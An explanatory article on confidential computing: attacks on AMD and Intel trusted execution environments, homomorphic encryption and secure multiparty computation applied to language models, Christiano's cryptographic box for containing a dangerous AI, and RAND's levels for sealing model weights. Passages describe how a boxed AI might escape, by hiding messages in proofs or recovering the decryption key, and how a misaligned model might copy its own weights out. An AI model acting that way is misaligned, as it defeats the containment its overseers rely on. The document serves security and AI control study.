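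Researchers at the security centre CISPA found StackWarp and demonstrated it against two common login and administration programs and RSA encryption keys. CISPA lists every AMD processor generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as vulnerable. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* excludes the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series, which predate SEV-SNP, and rates the flaw low or medium depending on the version of the scoring system.

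Three of the attacks come from related work at ETH Zurich. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misled AMD's security co-processor while the protections were starting up. *Mior* (2026) describes a separate flaw with a similar effect. The Mior attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, traces the third attack to data that the processor leaves in its cache. To recover the disk key in their test, the researchers changed the virtual machine's own software so that it paused at the right moment. They also describe how a real attacker could do this without changing that software.

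AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious some of these flaws are. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports an attack that works every time and gives the hypervisor full access to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates its severity 4.0 out of 10 and describes an attack that needs precise timing and may corrupt data. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9. Both scores count a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers read protected memory in both cases. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the danger for a customer who uses a TEE to keep a secret.

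AMD has fixed the flaws, but the person who has to install a fix may be the attacker. Attestation helps because the signed report includes the versions of the machine's security components. For StackWarp and Fabricked, AMD publishes the minimum versions a customer should require on most of the affected chips. A key service can refuse to release a secret to any machine that reports an older version. Customers have to update the required versions after every disclosure, and this check didn't protect them before the researchers found the flaws.

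All five attacks are on AMD processors, partly because Intel's TDX doesn't depend on a security co-processor like the one that Staleus deceives. But in August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware for vulnerabilities in the TDX module that it rated high severity. Another 2026 study, TDXRay, showed how a host could infer sensitive data by watching when and where a protected machine uses its memory. Intel (*TDXRay*, 2026) leaves it to the software inside the TEE to avoid memory access that depends on secrets. AMD (*TDXRay*, 2026) calls such techniques known and out of scope, so its exclusions aren't limited to physical attacks.

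### Why an attestation key matters more than a memory page

A leaked page of memory reveals a few thousand bytes from one machine at one moment. This could be serious if the page held the GitHub token, but the owner can replace the token, and the attacker then has to start again. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report stating that any code they choose is running safely inside a TEE. Key services that accept the report will then send the attacker their secrets, including ones created after the theft.

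The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's server either. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel key from a fully updated machine and could then sign reports for any computer, with or without a TEE. Accepting only recent versions doesn't help, because the stolen key came from a machine with the highest trust status. Guarding the data centre well doesn't prevent the theft, because the attacker can buy a suitable server and extract its key at home.

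The attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers hadn't broken any GPU. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from someone else's computer as their own, then ran a language-model application that passed the checks with no TEE protection. A customer would have seen valid reports for both the CPU and the GPU. The researchers told The Hacker News that this let them read a customer's data and even return false results.

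One of the WireTap demonstrations targeted Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private by processing it in TEEs. Its machines share a master secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, recounts how the researchers joined the project's test network with a forged report and received that secret.

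Forged measurements, as in Mior and DDRop, are less powerful. They falsify a report about one virtual machine on hardware the attacker has already compromised, and the attacker can't use them on another computer. But they have the same effect on a key service that trusts that machine.

An accurate attestation report can still mislead the customer. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker could divert the connection so that the customer checked a legitimate server but encrypted the data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in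 WhatsApp.

### Are physical attacks really out of scope?

Intel and AMD have a reasonable technical case. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Servers need up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up some protection. Both companies had also said publicly, before these attacks, that they didn't offer full protection against people with physical access. They think customers should choose a cloud company they trust to guard the building.

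That condition is sensible for a large data centre. The Ritual developer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, and points out that planting an interposer there would leave traces and probably involve several people. Someone who hacks the hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer, because it is a physical circuit board. In such a data centre, a TEE still protects a customer from remote intruders and from administrators who can't reach the servers, provided the owner keeps it updated.

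Confidential computing is a poor fit for blockchain networks that let strangers contribute machines, because each machine's operator has physical access to it and may have a financial motive to cheat. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, which handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The hardware makers never promised to protect this use, so the projects that relied on the technology bear much of the responsibility.

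Cloud customers fall somewhere in between. The industry promotes confidential computing as protection even from the cloud company, but that company's technicians can open the servers. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, an interposer could get in through an insider, tampering before delivery, or a legal order. The attacker needs only one brief visit and can do the rest by software. Customers with more valuable secrets should take less comfort from the makers' position. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attacks for protecting the weights of the most dangerous models.

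If the makers said nothing more, my main objection to their position would be that, in practice, customers often can't check the condition it depends on.

An ordinary Intel report shows that a chip is genuine and which code it runs, but not where the chip is or who has physical access to it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report from Google's TDX machines carries no Google signature, so a machine in someone's basement could produce one that looks the same. Microsoft's reports do show that a machine is running in Azure, but customers can't fully verify the Microsoft software underneath.

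Several projects now try to verify where a processor is, or accept only particular processors that they know are in secure buildings. Intel has published a standard way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a given machine, but operators have to choose to adopt it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack for which the company released fixes, even though the attack was outside its threat model.

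None of this protects a customer from the cloud company, or from a government that can compel it to cooperate. Spreading the work over several companies helps detect false results, because one honest machine can reveal a discrepancy. But it weakens secrecy if every machine holds the whole secret, since an attacker then needs to break only one. The essay suggests dividing the secret with secure multiparty computation, which adds delay and network traffic.

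## Can an agent compute on data it cannot decrypt?

Code inside a TEE works on decrypted data, so a flaw in the chip can expose it. Two branches of cryptography let machines compute without decrypting the data. With homomorphic encryption, one machine computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result. With secure multiparty computation (MPC), several machines each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless alone, and compute the result together. Researchers have run language models with billions of parameters both ways, though very slowly. An agent that can't read the data also can't read the answer, and faster computation won't fix that.

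### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

Three cryptographers suggested in 1978 that a machine might be able to run any calculation on encrypted data, but nobody had a convincing scheme until Craig Gentry published one in 2009. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares the idea to a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers, so she locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with built-in gloves. The workers can assemble a ring inside, but only she can unlock the box.

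Suppose the owner of some messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ encrypts them as *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ with a public key *pk*, and keeps the secret key *sk*. A worker without *sk* can apply a function *f* to the ciphertexts with a procedure called Evaluate, such that:

Decrypt(*sk*, Evaluate(*pk*, *f*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ)) = *f*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ)

Gentry also requires the result to be no larger and no harder to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however complicated *f* is. Without this requirement, a worker could satisfy the equation by sending back the original ciphertexts and the name of *f*, leaving the owner to decrypt them and compute *f*. The encryption is fully homomorphic if it satisfies both the equation and this requirement for every function.

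A simplified scheme by Gentry and three colleagues shows how an agent can compute on data it cannot decrypt. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, the owner finds the distance to the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether it is odd or even.

The owner might encrypt the bit 1 once as 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 and again as 5 + 4 × 101 = 409. A worker who doesn't know the key can multiply them to get 290,390, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, the owner reads a 1, which is correct for 1 × 1. The sum, 1,119, is 8 more than a multiple of 101, so the owner reads a 0, which is also correct because 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit arithmetic. Additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any circuit.

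The small numbers 3 and 5 are called noise, and they grow with every operation because adding encrypted values adds their noise and multiplying them multiplies it. If the worker multiplies 290,390 by 409 again, the result is 75 more than one multiple of 101 but only 26 less than the next. Because 26 is even, the owner reads a 0 instead of a 1. Real keys are much longer and leave room for more operations, but a long enough calculation will still produce too much noise to decrypt correctly.

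Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is for the owner to give the worker an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the worker can run it homomorphically on the encrypted key and the noisy ciphertext. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, whose noise comes only from the decryption step. If the scheme can handle its own decryption and one more operation, the worker can keep refreshing ciphertexts and compute for as long as necessary. In the jeweller's version, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the first box's key, and unlocks it there.

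The worker must also follow a fixed sequence of steps. An ordinary program can find a name in a sorted list by looking at a few entries, but a worker on encrypted data has to process every entry, because skipping some would reveal that they didn't matter. The owner can cut this work by a factor of 100 by revealing which 1% of the data contains the relevant files. The owner must also set the length of the answer in advance, and the worker pads or cuts the result to fit.

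### Splitting numbers between two servers

MPC hides data by splitting it into shares. Suppose a client wants two servers to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so the count returns to 0 after 999. The client picks a random number, 700, as server A's share of the 12. Server B's share is then 312, because 700 + 312 = 1,012, which wraps round to 12. The client splits the 30 in the same way.

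| | Server A | Server B | Combined, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first number | 700 | 312 | 12 |
| Shares of the second number | 550 | 480 | 30 |
| Each server's total | 250 | 792 | 42 |

Each server adds its own shares without contacting the other, and the client combines the two totals to get 42. Each server's shares reveal nothing to it about the secrets, however much computing power it has. Server B's 312, for example, is consistent with every possible secret because server A's share could be any number.

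Multiplication is harder. Expanding (700 + 312) × (550 + 480) gives four products, and two of them, 700 × 480 and 312 × 550, need a number from each server. The servers can't swap shares, because that would reveal the secrets.

One common solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers and their product in advance, say *u* = 5, *v* = 8 and *w* = 40. Neither server knows these values. The servers then work out and reveal two differences, 12 − 5 = 7 and 30 − 8 = 22, which disclose nothing about 12 and 30 as long as *u* and *v* stay secret. The product of the original numbers is:

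*w* + 7*v* + 22*u* + 7 × 22 = 40 + 56 + 110 + 154 = 360

To calculate its share of this sum, each server only has to multiply its shares by the known numbers 7 and 22 and add the results. The servers can do many multiplications at once, but whenever one multiplication depends on the result of another, they have to exchange messages again.

The secrecy depends on the servers not pooling their shares. If there are three or more parties and no two collude, MPC can compute any function without relying on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Lysandre Terrisse's *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* explains that two parties can't do this for every function. Two-server systems therefore need such an assumption, or a helper to prepare the random numbers.

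### What it costs to run a language model

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters on homomorphically encrypted prompts. They found that encrypted inference was about ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference and judged it impractical for many interactive uses. Only 20% of the systems ran an unmodified standard model while keeping the whole prompt encrypted.

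A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Cerium* (2025) reports the first encrypted run of the prompt stage for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) does the same on a single GPU, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) automates dividing the work among several GPUs. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) also report timings for generating an answer.

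| Source | Model | Hardware | Processing the prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B | Several GPUs | 43 s | – |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues (*Cachemir*) | Llama-3-8B | GPU | – | Under 100 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | – |
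| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | – |

These times aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in more than their hardware. Park and colleagues used a 4,096-token prompt but encrypted only the last 128 tokens, which suits a sensitive question about a public document. Fan and colleagues encrypted 128 tokens, as did You and colleagues.

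Even the best of these speeds would be very slow for an agent. At 33 seconds per token, a 200-token tool call would take almost two hours, and agents often make dozens of calls. The models are also far weaker than those people now use as agents.

Much of the computing time goes to operations that language models need but the encryption doesn't directly support. Most of these systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. It can't directly compute exponentials or divisions, so designers replace them with long polynomial approximations. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that functions requiring these approximations took more than 70% of the time *Cachemir* needed to generate a token. They moved some of these functions to a second scheme that uses encrypted lookup tables. For softmax,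 which turns a model's raw scores into proportions, moving only the division cut the time from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. The complete system generated tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*.

Fan and colleagues found a different bottleneck in the prompt stage. When an earlier method was scaled up to Llama-3-8B, the matrix arithmetic in each layer took 44 seconds, 28 of which were spent converting the model's weights into the right format. They arranged the data so that they could reuse the converted weights and made several other changes, which together reduced the time for the whole model from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

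Improvements like these suggest that running times will keep falling. In tests by You and colleagues, BERT-Base, a small model for analysing text, ran in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU. The developers of the underlying method had reported 602 seconds on the same type of GPU in 2025. Adding hardware helps less. For Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs were less than four times as fast as one, because the GPUs spend time exchanging data and some steps must wait for others.

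MPC is faster but needs a lot of communication. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a test with BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, on two servers with one GPU each. Processing 128 tokens took about 3 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic between the servers. That single run also needed about 37 gigabytes of key material, prepared in advance. *PUMA* (2023) reports running a larger model, LLaMA-7B, securely in five minutes. In published timings for that model, reading eight tokens and generating one took about 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic.

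Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *SecMoE* that existing private inference systems fell up to a hundredfold short of practical model sizes. They worked on mixture-of-experts models, which save time by using only some of their parameters for each token. A server that could see which parameters a token needed would learn something about the token, so their protocol selects the parameters without revealing the choice. With it, they ran a model 63 times larger in 15.2 times the time.

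Most of these systems assume that every party is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *FuseFSS* states this assumption, as do Fan and colleagues and both groups led by researchers named Yu. The assumption is a weak basis for trusting an unknown server, which could run a different calculation and return a false answer. Some systems avoid it, such as Mosformer, a three-party system from 2025 designed to be secure against parties that break the rules, which *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites.

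A TEE is far faster than either method, so cryptography makes sense only for owners who can't accept the risk of trusting the hardware.

### The answer is encrypted too

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to check encrypted blood tests and book an appointment for every patient whose potassium level is too high. The agent can compare each level with the limit, but the result is an encrypted yes or no, so it can't tell which patients need an appointment.

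An agent can still make some kinds of choices using encrypted data. If *b* is an encrypted bit, the agent can compute *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, which equals *x* when *b* is 1 and *y* when *b* is 0. The agent has to carry out both branches of the program, but it keeps the right result without knowing which one it kept. This works for numbers but not for actions, because anyone watching the clinic's booking system can see whether it receives a request.

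Encryption already causes difficulty when a model writes a sentence. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) points out that the number of the predicted token is still encrypted, so a program can't simply look up that token to feed it back into the model. Without a way around this, the user has to decrypt every token and send it back encrypted. The paper introduces a method for continuing under encryption, which places tokens with similar meanings next to each other so that a small error from encryption noise yields a related word. Even with this method, the harness still has to read a finished tool request before it can pass it on.

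So someone has to decrypt the answer, and security depends mainly on what they agree to decrypt. If the hospital's key service decrypted whatever the agent submitted, a hijacked agent could submit the patients' complete records. It could also disguise a record by adding an encrypted zero, which changes the ciphertext but not the contents. A ciphertext doesn't show which calculation produced it, so the key service needs to check the decrypted answer, repeat the calculation, or require a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the permitted calculation.

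A service that does this acts as a broker. It could also make the booking itself and return nothing to the agent, as GitHub's separate job does when it files issues. If it instead returns the yes or no, the agent learns one fact about each patient, and many such facts together can reveal more.

CaMeL's opaque references let an agent pass data between tools without reading it, and they need no special encryption. Homomorphic encryption also protects the data from whoever runs the machine the tools run on. An owner who runs that machine gains very little from the encryption, because the restriction on the agent comes from the decryption policy, and a program holding the unencrypted data could enforce the same policy thousands of times faster.

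### Calculations that suit encryption

Homomorphic encryption works best when the calculation is fixed in advance and the result goes straight to the key's owner. Gentry's rule is that it helps whenever an encrypted response is acceptable. A hospital could have a cloud company add up costs, compute a risk score or search its encrypted records, and then decrypt the answer itself. An agent could arrange the job and deliver the encrypted result, since neither task requires knowing the result. A single pass through a small model is also feasible. BERT-Base took 15 seconds under encryption on one H100 (You et al.), which would be tolerable for sorting confidential letters overnight.

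MPC has a particularly useful application in threshold signing, in which several parties sign a message together although none of them ever holds the whole key. A Schnorr signature, a common type, shows why this can be cheap. To sign a message, the owner of a secret key *x* picks a random number *k*, computes a public number *e* from the message and a public value derived from *k*, and publishes:

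*s* = *k* + *ex*

The secret numbers are only added or multiplied by a public number *e*, so the parties can work on their shares separately. If two parties hold *x*₁ and *x*₂, which add up to *x*, each picks its own random *k*ᵢ and computes *s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *ex*ᵢ. The sum of *s*₁ and *s*₂ is a valid signature. Real protocols add a step to stop a dishonest party from choosing its random number after seeing the other's.

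The owner can also split a secret among three parties so that any two can recover it. Suppose the secret is 5. The owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and gives each party one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Real systems do this with arithmetic modulo a large prime.

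An owner could give an agent's machine one share of a signing key and keep another on a server that checks each message. A hijacked agent couldn't sign anything alone, and an intruder who broke into the server would get only one share. This removes the single store of secrets that makes a broker an attractive target. But the server still has to decide which messages to sign, so its rules matter as much as a broker's. The method also doesn't help directly with bearer tokens, because the receiving service expects the whole token.

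### Encrypting the AI instead

In 2010, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption the other way round, to protect the world from an AI. He imagined that someone had designed a very capable, possibly dangerous AI and wanted to get something useful out of it without letting it affect anything else. Running it on an isolated computer might not be enough, since computers give off heat and radio waves that a clever enough program could perhaps exploit.

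Christiano suggested encrypting the AI's program and running it homomorphically on a machine kept well away from the secret key. The AI can think and study whatever data people give it, but everything it writes is encrypted, so the machine's operator sees only meaningless numbers.

His argument that this is safe relies on the definition of secure encryption, which requires that nobody without the key can feasibly tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another. If the dangerous AI could detectably affect the outside world, an observer could tell whether the machine was running that AI or a harmless program of the same length, and would have broken the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI can't have any effect that an observer could feasibly detect.

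A box that never opened would be useless, so Christiano added an automatic check. In his main example, people ask the AI to write a second AI that is provably friendly. The steps are:

1. The AI runs under encryption and writes its answer to an encrypted output.
2. The operators destroy the AI.
3. Still under encryption, a program tests whether the answer is the code of a provably friendly AI. The operators decrypt only the result of the test, which is a single bit.
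4. If the answer passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt what it produces. If it failed, they decrypt nothing more.

The cryptography guarantees nothing about the answer after decryption, so safety then depends on the check. Christiano accepted that certifying friendliness was probably incredibly difficult, although he thought it might be easier than building a friendly AI. The box is safer for problems that have one correct answer that a program can verify. If a problem has several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give. For example, software can reliably check a mathematical proof, but a theorem usually has many proofs, and an AI could choose one that carries a hidden message.

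The guarantee also depends on the secret key staying secret. Christiano noted that the computer handling the key might leak traces of it through radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might recover the key from sensor data.

### Is the box too slow?

A later LessWrong post argues that such a box will never be practical. It puts the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at between a thousand and a million times, and estimates that even several breakthroughs would only reduce it to between 10 and 100 times. It also argues that AI companies are very unlikely to accept such a slowdown voluntarily, because they make money by deploying their models.

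The post's wide range is consistent with the factor of ten thousand in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey, but its other figures look much less reliable. It gives about nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers. Processing 128 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly a trillion multiplications, which at that speed would need almost 300,000 years. The implementation by You and colleagues took a minute and a half on one GPU. The nine-second figure may be accurate for some exact method that multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, but CKKS computes approximately and handles thousands of pairs at once.

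The post also gives a formula in which the computation required doubles with each step added to the longest chain of operations. Bootstrapping is meant to avoid this doubling. In Gentry's definition of an efficient scheme, the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of operations.

In one respect, current benchmarks understate how much computation Christiano's box would need. Fan and colleagues and *Cachemir* encrypt the prompt but leave the model's weights unencrypted on the server. Christiano's box would have to encrypt the weights too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The post also discusses encrypting the AI's training. At ten thousand times the normal duration, a three-month training run would take 2,500 years on the same hardware. Christiano's proposal only requires running the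 AI under encryption, which takes far less computation, but an AI capable enough to be worth boxing would presumably be much larger than Llama-3-8B.

The post's last objection, which would apply even if the box needed little computation, is that whoever held the decryption key and ran the check would decide whether and when to release an extremely powerful AI. The author considers that concentration of power about as dangerous as a hostile AI, and suggests distributing the key among many parties, such as representatives of different countries, so that decryption needs the agreement of a minimum number. The parties would also run the whole computation by MPC, which the author estimates would make the box at least another hundred times slower.

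The second part of that remedy is unnecessary if the aim is only to stop any one party from opening the box alone. The parties can split the key as they would in threshold signing and cooperate only to decrypt, while a single machine does the long computation. They would still have to agree on the check, and whoever owned the machine could refuse to run it.

Terrisse replied to the objection about computational overhead by proposing that MPC replace homomorphic encryption. The owner of a dangerous program splits it into shares for three computers, which run it together and return shares of the result. None of the three can obtain any information about the program, even with unlimited computing power, provided they follow the protocol and don't pool their shares. Terrisse's earlier plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, had relied on a form of quantum encryption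 that Terrisse later found flawed.

Terrisse showed that the protocol works by running the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, in about three times the normal time. This is a poor guide to how much slower an AI would run, because all three sets of shares were in one program on one computer, so no messages crossed a network, and the unprotected version was already slow, at about three steps a second. The 3 seconds that *FuseFSS* needed for BERT-large are a better guide. A modern GPU normally processes such a short text with that model in milliseconds, so *FuseFSS* was probably hundreds of times slower.

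MPC is still much faster than homomorphic encryption. Two servers ran BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, in a fifth of the time that You et al. needed to run BERT-Base on one H100. The hardware differs and the comparison excludes the time needed to prepare the keys, but it supports Terrisse's claim that MPC is faster, though not the claimed factor of three.

Terrisse's box avoids the overhead of encryption but adds a risk of collusion. Any two of the three computers could reconstruct the AI by combining their shares, and a signal leaking from one machine to another could also allow this. Terrisse therefore recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart and shielding them against radio waves. The distance adds at least 3 millionths of a second to every message, and the computers have to exchange messages for each successive layer of multiplications.

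## Can a model be run by people who cannot copy its weights?

A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that only a trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt them. If everything works, the people who run the machine can send prompts and receive answers but can't copy the weights. The necessary chips are on sale, and some companies already run closed models in customers' own data centres. But this protection is weakest against someone who can physically open the server, which a customer who owns it can do at any time.

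### Who wants sealed weights

Hospitals and banks often can't send their data to an outside company. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but the developer of a closed model risks losing control of it if it hands over the weights. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes mistrust on three sides. The model's owner fears that an administrator will copy the model. The customer fears that the operator or the model's owner will misuse the customer's data, and the operator fears that its tenants' software will attack the machines.

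Developers also want to keep weights from their own staff, and from intruders who use stolen staff accounts. Agents are a newer concern. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. It was written for a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

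*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights rather than code or training data because the weights contain the result of nearly everything a developer spends on a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computers to run it, at a cost RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, and nobody can revoke the stolen copy the way an owner can revoke a stolen GitHub token.

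### From encrypted file to answer

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, the developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one held in a key management service. The developer can then store the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage or on the customer's disks.

Next, someone has to write the program that will load, decrypt and run the model inside the TEE. The program contains no secrets, because anyone could take it apart and find them. Since the weights arrive separately, the same program can run many models and may rarely need changing, so a careful audit remains useful for longer. The developer checks that the program won't leak weights, and the customer checks that it won't leak prompts. If they can't reproduce the build exactly, they can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code.

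Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* has looser requirements. The parties don't normally need to read each other's source code if they agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. Nvidia suggests a source review or outside audit for high-security uses. Skipping source review is easier for companies with proprietary code to accept, but it leaves the customer more exposed. The model's developer supplies the software that runs inside the TEE, and Nvidia acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against malicious software from that developer.

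When the program starts, it proves its identity to the key service and receives the decryption key, as the broker did in the earlier example. It then decrypts the weights and answers queries. The customer can also encrypt prompts so that only the TEE can read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat prompt encryption as a separate choice, since a system can hide the weights, the prompts or both.

The developer can also run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the protected area. This is harder to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The designers work around this by leaving the TEE running continuously and holding the key in its encrypted memory.

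### Sealing weights from their owner

Encrypting a finished model does not protect copies made during training. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might never have direct access to the weights.

The simpler way to do this is to secure the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy the unencrypted version. An insider could still copy the weights before then. Training the model inside a TEE would prevent that, but the hardware is less ready for training than for answering queries. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 from around the start of 2026, Nvidia's H100 generation doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training, and the newer Blackwell generation is only beginning to.

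An owner who is locked out of a model can't recover it if something goes wrong. For its highest security level, RAND recommends having no recovery system for the keys, so an owner who lost a key would also lose the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND developed its levels with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

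| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main additions for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management service |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | TEEs, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
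| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or a specialised sealed device |

At SL4, RAND sets three conditions for a TEE. The TEE must resist physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release that key. It may run only signed code that auditors have checked, and that code must output nothing except the model's response.

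For models in use at SL5, RAND proposes a device that resembles a hardware security module but stores the weights as well as the keys. Its hardware would allow only queries and limited fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and a tamperproof case would protect it from physical attack. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

Commercial chips still fall short of SL4, mainly because their makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues add that Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the model. Even if all the code is signed, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. The draft suggests Ascend-CC, a research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted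 computing base and checks the sequence of tasks. It also suggests allowing only operations verified to be safe in combination.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. They disagreed much more about the top security levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

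### Limiting what can leave

Frontier models are very large files, so defenders can slow theft by limiting outgoing data. An attacker could copy a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 14 minutes. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit all outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. Copying the whole model would then take about 20 years.

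However, a thief might not need the whole file. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises planning as if the useful portion were at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the theft would take two years.

The limit also restricts honest users. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or a few hundred tokens per second shared among everyone using that installation. This is far too little for a popular chatbot, which helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

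Thiergart and colleagues propose saving capacity by keeping systems that exchange a lot of data inside the protected area, and by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. It is therefore better suited to models that a developer uses internally than to models it sells to the public.

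At SL3, RAND suggests a looser arrangement for researchers, who could run any code on the weights but each take out only a gigabyte of results per month. One researcher would need about 83 years to remove a terabyte. RAND's example allows at most 50 accounts, which together could remove a terabyte in 20 months. The limit therefore protects much better against a single dishonest employee than against an intruder who has taken over many accounts.

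### What is on sale, and what is still a recommendation

The large laboratories have long said they want this technology. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending confidential computing to AI chips, as elsiejang1 recounts. That same month, Google DeepMind's safety framework included the technology in the company's highest security level. At that level, weights should be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", meaning that even several employees acting together shouldn't normally be able to reach them.

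Those statements describe goals, and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) still lacked the feature in October 2025, according to a Google representative whom elsiejang1 met at a workshop. From public documents, elsiejang1 concluded that only Nvidia's chips offered it natively. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, so it can't seal every copy of a model this way unless it restricts that model to machines that have the feature.

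The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories don't publicly state which RAND level they have reached. The speaker estimates that most are finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this informed guess is right, most laboratories are below the level at which RAND calls for TEEs.

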